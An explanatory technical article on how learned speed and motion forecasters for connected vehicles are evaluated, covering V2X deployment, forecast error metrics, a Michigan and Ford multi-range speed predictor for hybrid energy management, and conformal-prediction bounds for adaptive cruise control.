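# Learned Speed Prediction and Collision Avoidance for Connected Vehicles: How Their Safety Is Evaluated

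## Speed and motion forecasts in a car, and how their errors are measured

Speed prediction estimates from recent data how fast a road vehicle will be travelling some seconds or minutes from now. Motion prediction also estimates position, such as where the car ahead will be or whether the car in the next lane is about to move over. A model that does either is a forecaster, and the length of time its output covers is the forecast horizon. Engineers used to write forecasters by hand, as rules of physics and driving habit. Learned forecasters, which take their parameters from large collections of recorded traffic, now give the best results on the standard tests, according to Yao's (2026) doctoral thesis at the Free University of Berlin, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*.

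A connected vehicle also exchanges radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment, so its forecaster can use data that the car's own sensors could not collect. The main safety use of these forecasts is collision avoidance. The car brakes, steers or warns its driver when it forecasts that two vehicles will be in the same place at the same time. Evaluating such a system begins with measuring how often its forecasts are wrong and by how much.

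### From sensing to braking

In the usual design, four pieces of software run one after another, many times a second. Perception combines readings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning into a list of nearby road users, each with a position, speed and heading on a map. The forecaster uses the last few seconds of that list to predict each road user's future path. The planner chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, the car running the software, to keep it clear of the forecast paths. The controller turns the plan into throttle, steering and brake pressure.

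Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, its lead vehicle, at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 30 m, and the lead vehicle begins to brake at 3 m/s². Half a second later, the lead vehicle has slowed by only 1.5 m/s and the gap has shrunk by less than 40 cm. A planner that assumes both cars will hold their present speeds calculates almost 20 seconds until contact, which gives no reason to brake. If it instead uses a forecast that the lead vehicle will keep braking, it calculates just under four seconds. If the ego vehicle starts to brake at that half-second point, it can avoid a collision by braking at 2.6 m/s². If it starts three seconds after the lead vehicle did, it must brake hard, at about 5.5 m/s². Both figures are minimums that leave no gap between the bumpers at the closest point, so they don't include any safety margin, meaning distance, time or braking capacity kept in reserve in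 case the forecast is wrong.

Human drivers predict how other vehicles will move without doing arithmetic. Yao gives the example of a driver near an intersection who considers at once that the car in front may slow to yield, keep going, or turn. Most forecasting models likewise predict several paths for each vehicle and assign each path a probability. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup, in which the model takes the map and the past positions, velocities and headings of everyone in the scene, and outputs a fixed number K of possible paths with confidence scores.

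The one-way chain from forecast to plan is a simplification, because the ego vehicle affects the traffic around it. If it signals and edges over, the car behind in the next lane may well drop back. A forecaster that ignores the ego vehicle's plan cannot predict that gap, and Yao notes that a strict cascade of forecast and plan is known to make cars overly cautious. Some researchers now compute the forecast and the plan jointly. Others train a single network to go straight from sensor input to a planned path, though the competitive systems of this kind still keep motion forecasting as an explicit intermediate task. Most designs therefore produce a forecast that engineers can extract and score.

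### What the radio adds, and how many cars have it

Cameras, radar and lidar mostly need a line of sight, but radio depends on one less, if at all. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses the term V2X (vehicle-to-everything) for wireless messages that vehicles exchange with each other, with pedestrians and cyclists, and with roadside infrastructure. Messages between vehicles are called V2V, and those between a vehicle and roadside equipment are called V2I.

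A connected car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking state up to ten times a second. It receives the same data from nearby connected cars and, from a connected traffic light, the current phase and the time until the next change. In the example above, the ego vehicle would receive a message that the lead vehicle was braking, and would not have to infer it from a small change in the gap. Messages can also report hazards the sensors cannot see. *It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software subsidiary CARIAD, gives the example of a car broken down just beyond a sharp bend. Some V2X messages serve traffic management and do little to help forecasting. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* describes signals that stay green longer for an approaching school bus, and a trial in Salt Lake City in which signals gave snowplows priority.

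At the end of 2026, connected-vehicle technology is not widely deployed, and it is rarer in cars than at the roadside. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the United States set aside radio spectrum for connected vehicles in 1999 and gave part of it to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed users in 2020. In November 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), a version of the technology based on mobile phone standards. ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025) explains that the rules allowed carmakers and road agencies to move beyond temporary waivers. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the federal plan of August 2024 aims for V2X on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028, and at traffic lights in a quarter of the largest metropolitan areas.

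Progress since then looks modest compared with those targets. Atlanta became the country's first "Day One Deployment District" only in September 2025, according to *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* (2025), a release from 5GAA, the industry association that promotes the technology. A $60 million federal programme with sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona was still demonstrating its readiness in the summer of 2026. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas in July and Utah in August, with Arizona to follow later in the year. They included cars with radios built in by the manufacturer and cars with add-on units, and the systems sent out signal status and warnings of red-light violations.

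Volkswagen accounts for much of the known total of cars with V2X in Europe. It has built more than two million cars with Car2X, its name for V2X, and CARIAD puts the number at 2.3 million. Even if all of them stayed in the European Union, they would make up about one in a hundred of its roughly 250 million cars. Germany's motorway company has fitted over 1,000 roadworks trailers with V2X radios, and Austria has roadside units along its whole motorway network.

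Counts are more careful in China, where carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X radios in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of new cars, according to 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, an article in National Business Daily. The country had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) forecasts that about a quarter of vehicles will have the radios by 2030 if government mandates tighten. The mandates may tighten, as a draft national standard from July would require the radios in new commercial buses and lorries starting 25 months after it takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that work has begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles generally.

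Even where roadside equipment exists, its data does not yet reach the car's automated driving system. In China's "vehicle-road-cloud" programme, which 22 car companies have joined, functions are due to reach drivers through apps and the dashboard this year, and the link to the automated driving system is planned for 2027 (张, 2026, *"车路云一体化"产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局*).

Most learned forecasters used to steer or brake cars on public roads use only on-board sensors. Robotaxis are the clearest example. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, covers Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco and reported in July that Tesla had opened its own service in Miami, its fifth metropolitan market.

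Like a robotaxi, a car with navigation assist, which drives a route under the driver's supervision, has to anticipate other traffic, though not necessarily with a learned model. In China, navigation assist had reached 34.2% of passenger cars this year, according to 郭 (2026), in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*. If this share and the share of cars with C-V2X both refer to new cars, at least seven in eight of the cars with navigation assist have no C-V2X radio.

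### Errors in speed

Take a forecaster that puts the lead vehicle's speed over the next five seconds at 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 m/s. The car in fact travels at 22, 20, 19, 16 and 14 m/s. The errors are 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4 m/s. Two averages of such errors are in common use, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\hat v_t-v_t\right| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat v_t-v_t\right)^2}$$

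Here $\hat v_t$ is the forecast speed at step $t$, $v_t$ is the recorded speed and $T$ is the number of steps. The MAE is 9/5, or 1.8 m/s. The RMSE is the square root of 27/5, about 2.3 m/s. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight. The last two seconds account for 25 of the 27 in the sum of squared errors.

Neither MAE nor RMSE shows whether a forecast is too fast or too slow. Every error in the toy forecast is an overestimate, which would make the ego vehicle brake late. A forecast that was too slow by the same amounts would have the same MAE and RMSE, but would only make the car brake unnecessarily. Both measures also depend heavily on the horizon. The toy forecast is off by 1 m/s two seconds ahead and by 4 m/s five seconds ahead, so an error figure is hard to interpret without its horizon. Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the RMSE of forecast positions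 separately for each second from one to five.

### Errors in position

For paths, the basic quantity is displacement error, the distance in metres between the forecast position and the position the vehicle reached. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set out the standard definitions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last one:

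$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat y_t-y_t\right\| \qquad \text{FDE}=\left\|\hat y_T-y_T\right\|$$

where $\hat y_t$ and $y_t$ are now positions on the road surface. Consider a cut-in, in which a car from the neighbouring lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane close ahead. The forecaster puts out two paths. Path A, with a probability of 0.7, has the car stay where it is; path B, with 0.3, has it change lanes more slowly than it really does. The table gives the car's sideways distance from the middle of the ego vehicle's lane, in metres, on the assumption that both paths are exactly right about its progress along the road.

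| Second | Recorded | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Path A has an ADE of 8.0/5 = 1.6 m and an FDE of 3.5 m. Path B has an ADE of 2.6/5 = 0.52 m and an FDE of 1.0 m.

With several paths on offer, the usual practice is to score only the best:

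$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat y_t^{(k)}-y_t\right\| \qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\left\|\hat y_T^{(k)}-y_T\right\|$$

If a forecaster outputs more than K paths, only the K most probable count. In this example, minADE₂ is 0.52 m and minFDE₂ is 1.0 m. With K = 1, only path A counts, and the errors are 1.6 m and 3.5 m. Benchmarks commonly use K = 1 and K = 6. The best-of-K error is a fairly generous measure because it is low if any of the K paths was close, whereas a planner has to act before anyone knows which one was.

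The miss rate is the share of forecasts in which none of the K paths lands within a set distance of the recorded position. With a limit of 2 m, the cut-in is a miss at K = 1 (3.5 m) but not at K = 2 (1.0 m). Yao explains that Argoverse 2, a large public collection of recorded traffic, uses a fixed 2 m limit, while the Waymo Open dataset has separate limits along and across the direction of travel that grow with the vehicle's speed. Miss rates from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

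Brier-minFDE takes the probabilities into account by adding $(1-p)^2$ to the final error of the best path, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave that path. For the cut-in this is 1.0 + 0.7² = 1.49, with the 0.49 added because the forecaster gave the closest path a probability of only 0.3. The sum mixes metres with squared probabilities, so it is useful for ranking forecasters but hard to interpret in any other way.

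Real benchmarks have many more steps than five. They sample positions ten times a second and require forecasts of 3 seconds in Argoverse 1 (30 steps), 6 seconds in Argoverse 2 (60 steps) and 8 seconds in Waymo Open (80 steps). The recorded positions contain measurement noise, so very small differences between two forecasters may mean nothing. When a scene contains several cars, picking the best path for each one separately can combine paths that could not happen together, such as two cars in the same spot. A joint version, minSADE, averages the error over all the cars and picks the single best forecast of the whole scene.

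### Time-to-collision, alarms and two kinds of test

Displacement error is a property of the forecast. Time-to-collision (TTC) is a property of the traffic: the seconds until two vehicles touch if both keep their present motion. For two cars in one lane it is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes,

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}}-v_{\text{lead}}}$$

and it exists only while the ego vehicle is the faster. Half a second into the braking example the gap was 29.6 m and the closing speed 1.5 m/s, so the TTC was about 19.8 s, even though contact was just under four seconds away unless the ego vehicle braked. TTC has no forecast in it beyond constant speed, and minimum-distance rules deal with that weakness by allowing for hard braking by the lead vehicle. Some researchers prefer the inverse, here about 0.05 per second, because it falls to zero when the gap stops closing, where TTC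 itself runs off to infinity. Rao and colleagues use a two-dimensional form of it as one sign of a risky scene.

A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives "stays in lane" a probability of 0.7 on a thousand occasions, the car should stay in its lane on about 700 of them.

A false alarm is a warning or braking for a collision that was not going to happen. Frequent false alarms teach drivers to ignore the system, and sudden, needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. A missed alarm is a failure to warn or brake before a collision that happens, or that only someone else's reaction prevents. For a given forecaster, lowering the warning threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, so either rate means little without the other.

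An open-loop test runs the forecaster on recorded traffic and compares its forecasts with what the vehicles did. Nothing in the recording reacts to the forecasts, so a forecast that would have made the ego vehicle brake too late is scored only by how many metres it was off.

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its forecasts in a simulator, and the simulated traffic continues from the resulting situation. The car can crash during such a test. Rahmani and colleagues point to mounting evidence that displacement error poorly predicts how a model performs in closed-loop tests.

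## Speed forecasts over seconds, minutes and a whole trip: the Michigan and Ford system

Collision avoidance needs a forecast of the next few seconds. Engineers have also built speed forecasters for connected vehicles to save fuel or battery charge, which may require a forecast to the end of the trip. A group at the University of Michigan, working with Ford, has published such a system in stages since 2020. Most of its results concern hybrid cars in winter.

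A hybrid can switch its engine off and drive on the battery, but the engine also heats the cabin through its coolant. The coolant cools while the engine is off, and once it drops to somewhere between 40 and 50°C, the engine has to idle just to make heat. A controller that knows a long stop is coming can warm the coolant beforehand, but it needs plenty of notice because the temperature changes slowly. *Multi-horizon MPC and Its Application to the Integrated Power and Thermal Management*, a review chapter by Hu, Amini and colleagues (2025), gives response times of one to three seconds for engine power and about 30 seconds for the coolant.

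### The three ranges

The short-range forecast relies on V2X messages. In *Engine and Aftertreatment Co-Optimization of Connected HEVs*, Hu, Amini and colleagues (2020) set it at 5 to 20 seconds ahead, with one speed value per second. The car receives the timing of the next traffic light and an estimate of the queue there. Software calculates this estimate from connected cars' position and speed messages and from detector loops in the road, using a model of how queues build up and clear. The result is a "green window", the interval in which the car can pass the light without getting caught in the queue. A planner then chooses a smooth speed profile that brings the car to the light inside the window. The researchers call this eco-driving. In this mode, the short-range forecast is the car's own plan, and they assume the car follows it accurately. For cars that people drive normally, they assume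 an accurate short-range forecast is available.

How far ahead radio data can support an accurate forecast is not fully settled. The group's US patent, *Multi-range vehicle speed prediction using vehicle connectivity for enhanced energy efficiency* (2024), gives a horizon of 30 to 60 seconds for messages from roadside equipment and rules out horizons beyond 180 seconds.

For the long range, the 2020 system used records of earlier traffic on the same road. The average speed over all trips shows no clear pattern, because some cars stop at a given light and others drive through, so the researchers sorted past trips by when each car reached the first traffic light. They divided the light's 100-second cycle, which began when it turned red, into ten bins of ten seconds. A car that arrived 45 seconds after the change to red went into bin 5. Cars in bin 1 typically waited about 20 seconds at the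 first light, cars in bin 2 waited a few seconds, and those in bin 3 only slowed down. The lights along the road were coordinated, so the arrival time at the first one also roughly indicated what would happen at the later ones. The system used the average speed profile of the bin as its forecast for the rest of the trip. The forecast's uncertainty grew with every intersection, and some bins were much more predictable than others.

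Later versions added learned models. *A Multirange Vehicle Speed Prediction*, by the Michigan group and Ford engineers, uses a neural network for the medium range, beyond the reach of the radio data, and a Bayesian network for the long range. A Bayesian network represents how the probabilities of uncertain events depend on one another. For example, it could give cars that stopped at the second light a higher probability of stopping at the third than cars that did not. The forecasts for all three ranges change in real time with traffic.

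*A Data-Driven Spatio-Temporal Speed Prediction Framework for Energy Management of Connected Vehicles* (2022) separates the effects of place from those of time. Cars accelerate away from an intersection at about the same spot at any hour, but how long they stop there varies. The Bayesian network uses past trips to estimate the loads tied to places, and the system then adds time-dependent factors such as stop duration. The queue model still provides the short-range forecast.

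### How the controller joins the ranges

The controller is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises its next actions over a forecast of the near future. It decides how much power to draw from the battery, and the engine supplies the rest. At each second $t$ it looks for the battery power that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1}\dot m(i)\,\Delta t_1+\sum_{i=t+N}^{t_{\text{end}}}\dot m(i)\,\Delta t_2$$

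where $\dot m$ is the rate of fuel use, $N$ is the number of steps in the short range and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the end of the trip. The second sum runs over the coarse steps. In the 2025 chapter $N$ is 5, $\Delta t_1$ is one second and $\Delta t_2$ is ten seconds. For a trip with five minutes left, the controller therefore handles 5 fine steps and about 30 coarse ones, where a uniform one-second grid would need 300. It must keep the battery between 40% and 80% full and the coolant between 40 and 90°C, and finish the trip with the battery within 1% of its starting charge.

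The controller applies only the first second of the solution. It then moves the short window forward by one second, takes in new forecasts and solves the problem again. The long range shrinks by a second each time because the end of the trip is closer. A wrong forecast for the fourth minute can therefore be corrected many times before that minute begins.

### Fuel results on Plymouth Road

The test road was a stretch of Plymouth Road in Ann Arbor, about 2.2 miles long, with six signalised intersections and two lanes in each direction. The researchers rebuilt it in VISSIM, a traffic simulator, and calibrated the simulation with traffic volumes, turning shares and signal timings they had recorded between 4 and 5 p.m. Over four simulated hours they collected the trajectories of 1,531 vehicles, 50 of them eco-driving. Every simulated vehicle had a radio, which is far from true on any real road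 in 2026.

In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues compared fuel use for two cars, one from bin 7, where speeds varied a lot, and one from bin 8, where they varied little. The baseline was a rule-based controller with no forecast. With normal driving and exact knowledge of the whole trip, the new controller used 2.3% less fuel for the bin 7 car and 3.1% less for the bin 8 car. With the estimated long-range forecast, the bin 8 car kept its saving, but the bin 7 car's fell to 0.8%. The bin 7 car was a hard case because it came from the more variable bin and was an outlier within it. Two cars can illustrate how the method responds to forecast error, but they are too few to give a reliable average.

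Eco-driving saved more fuel than the controller did. On its own, it cut fuel use by 9.5% for the bin 7 car and 10.3% for the bin 8 car. Adding the controller with a perfect forecast saved a further 2.4% on average. Replacing the perfect long-range forecast with the estimate raised fuel use by 1.5% in bin 7 and 0.3% in bin 8, so the bin 7 car used only 0.7% less fuel than with eco-driving alone.

When the researchers lengthened the short range from 5 to 20 seconds, fuel use with the estimated forecast came close to fuel use with the perfect one, even for the bin 7 car. They explain that the controller charges the battery to its 80% limit early in the trip, after which the battery cannot absorb braking energy. With 20 seconds' notice of a stop, the controller can drain some charge first. But they assumed the short-range forecast was exact, so the experiment shows the value of an accurate 20-second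 forecast and doesn't show that such a forecast is possible.

The table sorts the hybrid-car fuel results by the information the controller had about the future. The first row comes from the original test of the controller, *Integrated Power and Thermal Management of Connected HEVs via Multi-Horizon MPC* (Hu, Amini and colleagues, 2020). That test used standard driving cycles, which are fixed schedules of speed against time.

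| Test | Knowledge of the next seconds | Knowledge of the rest of the trip | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and European cycles, Hu and colleagues (2020) | 20 s, accurate by assumption | Approximate, one value per 20 s | 17.6% and 4.6% against fixed rules |
| Plymouth Road, Hu and colleagues (2020) | 5 s, accurate by assumption | Exact | 2.3% and 3.1% against fixed rules |
| Plymouth Road, same paper | 5 s, accurate by assumption | Average profile of the bin | 0.8% and 3.1% against fixed rules |
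| European cycle, Hu and colleagues (2025) | 5 s, accurate by assumption | Exact, thinned to one value per 10 s | Over 3% against ordinary MPC |

The 17.6% saving is a modest gain over ordinary MPC with a short horizon, which saved up to 15.3% on the same cycle. The best possible controller, with full knowledge of the trip, would have saved 19.9%. The best evidence for using a realistic long-range forecast comes from the 2022 paper, whose controller used predicted loads over real-world driving cycles and came within 1% of the optimum. The patent applies the forecaster to cooling an electric car's battery. In its simulations, eco-driving and then optimised cooling give cumulative energy savings of 14% and 19%.

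The long-range forecast can be rough because a stop that comes four seconds later than forecast hardly affects the coolant, and the controller has many chances to adjust. Hu and colleagues conclude that approximate knowledge of the main stops and accelerations is enough to save fuel. In collision avoidance, however, four seconds are decisive, and the most important seconds fall within the short-range forecast, whose accuracy the Michigan studies mostly assumed rather than measured.

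### Learned forecasts from a car far ahead

Other groups did measure the error of learned speed forecasts. In *Traffic Forecasting using Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, Wong, Jiang and colleagues (2021) aimed to forecast a car's speed up to 40 seconds ahead, using radio messages from another car about a kilometre further along the motorway. The car behind will soon meet the traffic that the distant car has already met.

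They began with a car-following rule that Gordon Newell published in 2002. It assumes that each vehicle copies the motion of the one before it with a shift in time and space, because a jam travels backwards along the road at a roughly constant speed $w$. For the distant car $D$ and the ego vehicle $E$,

$$X_E(t)=X_D(t-T)-wT \qquad \hat v_E(t+\theta)=v_D(t+\theta-T)$$

where $X$ is position along the road, $T$ is the time shift and $\theta$ is how far ahead the forecast looks. Software solves the first equation for $T$ from the recorded positions. The second equation then reads the ego vehicle's future speed off the distant car's past. In steady traffic at speed $v$, with a distance $d$ between the cars, $T$ equals $d/(v+w)$. With $d$ = 1,300 m, $v$ = 20 m/s and $w$ = 5 m/s, the value the researchers used, that is 52 seconds. The rule cannot forecast further ahead than $T$, since the distant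 car has not yet reached that stretch of the jam.

Newell's rule captures a coming slowdown but misses the details, so Wong and colleagues trained long short-term memory (LSTM) neural networks to improve on it. An LSTM processes a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The most successful version predicted the rule's next errors instead of forecasting speed directly. Its inputs were the last 60 seconds of the ego vehicle's speed, Newell's forecast and the rule's recent errors. The software then added the predicted errors to Newell's forecast.

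The data came from five connected cars that drove for three hours in peak traffic near Detroit and exchanged satellite-based positions and speeds ten times a second. The study used two pairs of cars and a recording of 1,000 seconds. The main test covered two minutes in a traffic jam. Assuming that the ego vehicle would keep its current speed gave an average error of 3.94 m/s at 10 seconds and 6.78 m/s at 40 seconds. Newell's rule had an average error of 5.37 m/s at 10 seconds and 4.77 m/s at 40 seconds. The error-correcting network beat both between about 15 and 30 seconds and had the lowest average error over the whole horizon. Constant speed was slightly better than the network at shorter horizons, and Newell's rule was slightly better at longer ones.

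The radio data clearly helped. An LSTM given only the ego vehicle's speed had an average error of 6.23 m/s, compared with 4.61 m/s for assuming constant speed. A network that also took Newell's forecast as an input had an error of 5.43 m/s, still worse than constant speed. Only the network that learned the errors of Newell's rule did better than constant speed.

Wong and colleagues also tested the networks under distribution shift, a difference between the traffic a model learned from and the traffic it is used in. They trained the networks on the jam and tested them on faster, freely flowing traffic. The error-correcting network's average error was 2.61 m/s, much lower than in the jam, and the researchers consider this fairly good generalisation. But assuming constant speed gave a lower average error, 2.25 m/s. The errors fell because smooth traffic is easier to forecast.

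### Learned forecasts of the car in front

In *Deep Learning-Based Vehicle Speed Prediction for Ecological Adaptive Cruise Control*, Chada, Görges and colleagues (2022) forecast the speed of the lead vehicle over 5 and 10 seconds so that an electric car following it can save energy. Collecting radio data on real roads is slow, so they used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with road maps of two areas in Germany. They trained on the city of Kaiserslautern and a nearby motorway, with 3,000 vehicles on random routes in each network, and tested on a different town and motorway.

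The models received one of two sets of inputs. The smaller set contained the speeds of the lead vehicle and the car in front of it, the distance between them, the speed limit, the state of the next traffic light and the distance to it. The larger set added a second car further ahead and the light's future phases, which in practice would have to come by radio. At 5 seconds, the LSTM had an MAE of 2.06 m/s with the smaller set and 1.75 m/s with the larger. At 10 seconds, its MAE was 2.92 m/s with the larger set and 4.26 m/s with the smaller, which was worse than the 3.16 m/s from assuming constant speed. It also sometimes forecast that a car waiting at a red light was about to drive off. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, gained nothing from the larger set.

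The cruise controller saved on average up to 2.5% more energy with the LSTM's forecasts than with a constant-speed assumption, and it braked less abruptly. It has a strict minimum distance that increases with speed. But it calculates future distances from the forecast, so this rule protects the car only to the extent that the forecast is accurate, unless the controller also uses a bound on the speed error.

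The lowest errors come from Khanalipour, Mohammadi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Intelligent vehicle velocity forecasting based on the real highway data*. Their GRU forecasts a vehicle's speed over the next six seconds, in steps of 0.04 seconds, from ten seconds of speed history for that vehicle and up to four vehicles ahead of it. They assume that the histories of the vehicles ahead arrive by V2V radio. Their main innovation is to forecast the change from the present speed instead of the speed itself. Without this, the forecasts started with a visible jump and could be wrong by as much as 1.5 m/s only 0.04 seconds ahead. The MAE over six seconds was 0.241 m/s, about 58% lower than when assuming constant speed.

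The recordings come from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways. Errors from different collections are hard to compare because some traffic is harder to predict. The constant-speed column of the next table, which involves no learning, gives a rough idea of that difficulty. The errors for Khanalipour and Chada are averages over the prediction horizon, while those for Wong are for the moment named, in free-flowing traffic.

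| Study and learned model | Horizon | Learned model (m/s) | Constant speed (m/s) | Another simple rule (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanalipour and colleagues, GRU | 2 s | 0.058 | 0.193 | 0.060 (constant acceleration) |
| Same | 6 s | 0.241 | 0.576 | 0.364 (constant acceleration) |
| Chada and colleagues, LSTM, larger input set | 5 s | 1.75 | 2.12 | 2.75 (constant acceleration) |
| Same | 10 s | 2.92 | 3.16 | 5.26 (constant acceleration) |
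| Wong and colleagues, error-correcting LSTM | 20 s | 2.62 | 2.51 | 2.98 (Newell) |
| Same | 30 s | 3.28 | 2.83 | 3.08 (Newell) |
| Same | 40 s | 4.16 | 3.31 | 2.93 (Newell) |

Over six seconds on the German motorways, assuming constant speed gave an error of 0.58 m/s, about a quarter of the same method's error over five seconds in Chada's simulated traffic. The choice of vehicles probably helped keep this error low. Khanalipour and colleagues excluded vehicles that exceeded the speed limit. Each sample also needed 16 seconds of footage, ten for the history and six for the forecast. Because the drones filmed stretches of only about 420 m, a car averaging more than 26 m/s left the frame too soon to be included. The 2,564 remaining vehicles supplied between eight and nine samples each, one second apart, which implies that a typical vehicle stayed in view for about 24 seconds and travelled at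 around 18 m/s (65 km/h). Lorries and slow traffic probably make up much of the data, and fast cars closing on a queue are probably rare.

At two seconds, the GRU's advantage over constant acceleration is 0.0025 m/s, or about 4%. Emergencies begin in this part of the horizon, where the learned model is almost no better than the constant-acceleration rule, at least on average.

### How a low average error can hide a late reaction

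Average errors can hide rare failures, and the studies contain signs of them. Chada and colleagues found that their best model did not properly forecast a slowdown at a right turn, and that in a roundabout it was accurate for only about three seconds. The model's RMSE at 5 seconds was 2.84 m/s, 1.6 times its MAE. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 1.25, so a minority of forecasts must have been much worse than the rest. Wong and colleagues report that Newell's rule often predicted the depth of a slowdown correctly but placed it slightly too early or late. Khanalipour and colleagues give a maximum error in their main table, but only for the first step, 0.04 seconds ahead.

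This example shows the harm a late forecast can cause. The ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m. At time zero the lead vehicle starts braking at 7 m/s² and continues until it stops. Two forecasters, A and B, each issue a forecast once a second for the following six seconds. Neither forecast at time zero predicts the braking, so the two are identical and the comparison excludes them.

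One second later, the lead vehicle has slowed to 18 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 26.5 m. Forecaster B correctly forecasts a full stop. Its planner calculates that the ego vehicle must brake at 6.3 m/s², which is hard but possible, and the vehicles do not collide. Forecaster A treats the braking as a brief correction and forecasts that the lead vehicle will hold 18 m/s. Under that forecast, the ego vehicle needs to lose only 7 m/s within 26.5 m, which requires gentle braking of $7^2/(2\times 26.5) \approx 0.9$ m/s².

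At two seconds A corrects itself, but the ego vehicle is still doing 24 m/s and would now have to brake at about 11.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, more than an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the lead vehicle 1.3 seconds later with a speed difference of almost 12 m/s (42 km/h). These figures ignore the delay of the brakes, which would increase both the braking needed and the speed difference at impact.

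A's fatal forecast was 18 m/s throughout, while the lead vehicle's speeds were 11, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 m/s. The errors are 7, 14, 18, 18, 18 and 18, with a mean of 15.5 m/s. Suppose this is one of 1,000 forecasts in a test, that A is off by 0.22 m/s in all the others, and that B is off by 0.25 m/s every time. Then

$$\text{MAE}_A=\frac{999\times 0.22+15.5}{1000}\approx 0.235 \qquad \text{MAE}_B=0.25$$

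A looks about 6% better than B, and would win a comparison that used this measure alone.

In this test the problem would show in the RMSE, which is 0.55 m/s for A and 0.25 m/s for B. But with only one such stop in 100,000 forecasts, A's RMSE falls to 0.226 m/s and A leads on both measures. At one forecast per second, 100,000 forecasts cover 28 hours of driving, and stops this hard may well be rarer than that. Adding more ordinary driving data would therefore only help A. Its MAE would fall towards 0.22 m/s while B's stayed at 0.25 m/s, increasing A's lead on that measure from about 6% to about 12%. Scoring the braking events separately makes the difference clear, with an error of 15.5 m/s for A and 0.25 m/s for B.

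## Cruise control that keeps its distance using a bounded forecast

The minimum distance in Chada and colleagues' cruise controller is only as reliable as its speed forecast, whose error has no stated limit. Conformal prediction can supply a limit by using a forecaster's past errors to bound its next error with a stated coverage rate, the share of cases in which the error stays within the bound. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies such a bound to adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has set and slows down behind slower traffic. The controller takes the lead vehicle's position and speed as known and uses no V2X messages. It forecasts only a limit on how hard the lead vehicle will brake in the next hundredth of a second.

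### From past errors to a bound

Suppose an engineer runs a forecaster on 99 recorded cases that played no part in its training and sorts its errors by size. These are the calibration errors. If the next error comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, from below the smallest to above the largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest is therefore 90 in 100, so the 90th smallest error is a bound with a miss rate of 10%. In general, for $n$ calibration errors and a miss rate $\delta$, the bound is the $k$-th smallest error, with

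$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any forecaster and any pattern of errors. A poor forecaster gets a wide bound. The one requirement is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 errors would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet it.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no calibration error is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires $n$ to be at least $1/\delta-1$, so lower miss rates need more data. With 99 errors, the lowest miss rate that gives a finite bound is 1%, and the bound is then the largest error in the set.

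A controller also needs its bounds to hold at all steps of the horizon at once. Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, steered a simulated robot among 40 moving obstacles and divided the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. This works because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound). For a total miss rate of 1% over 50 steps, each step gets 0.02%, which takes at least 4,999 calibration examples. For five neighbouring vehicles at once, each vehicle gets 0.004% at each step, and the minimum rises to 24,999.

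The engineer can avoid the division by using the largest error in each recorded trajectory as its single score, and 99 trajectories are then enough for 1%. But errors grow with the horizon, so the last steps would set the bound for every step unless the engineer rescales the errors first.

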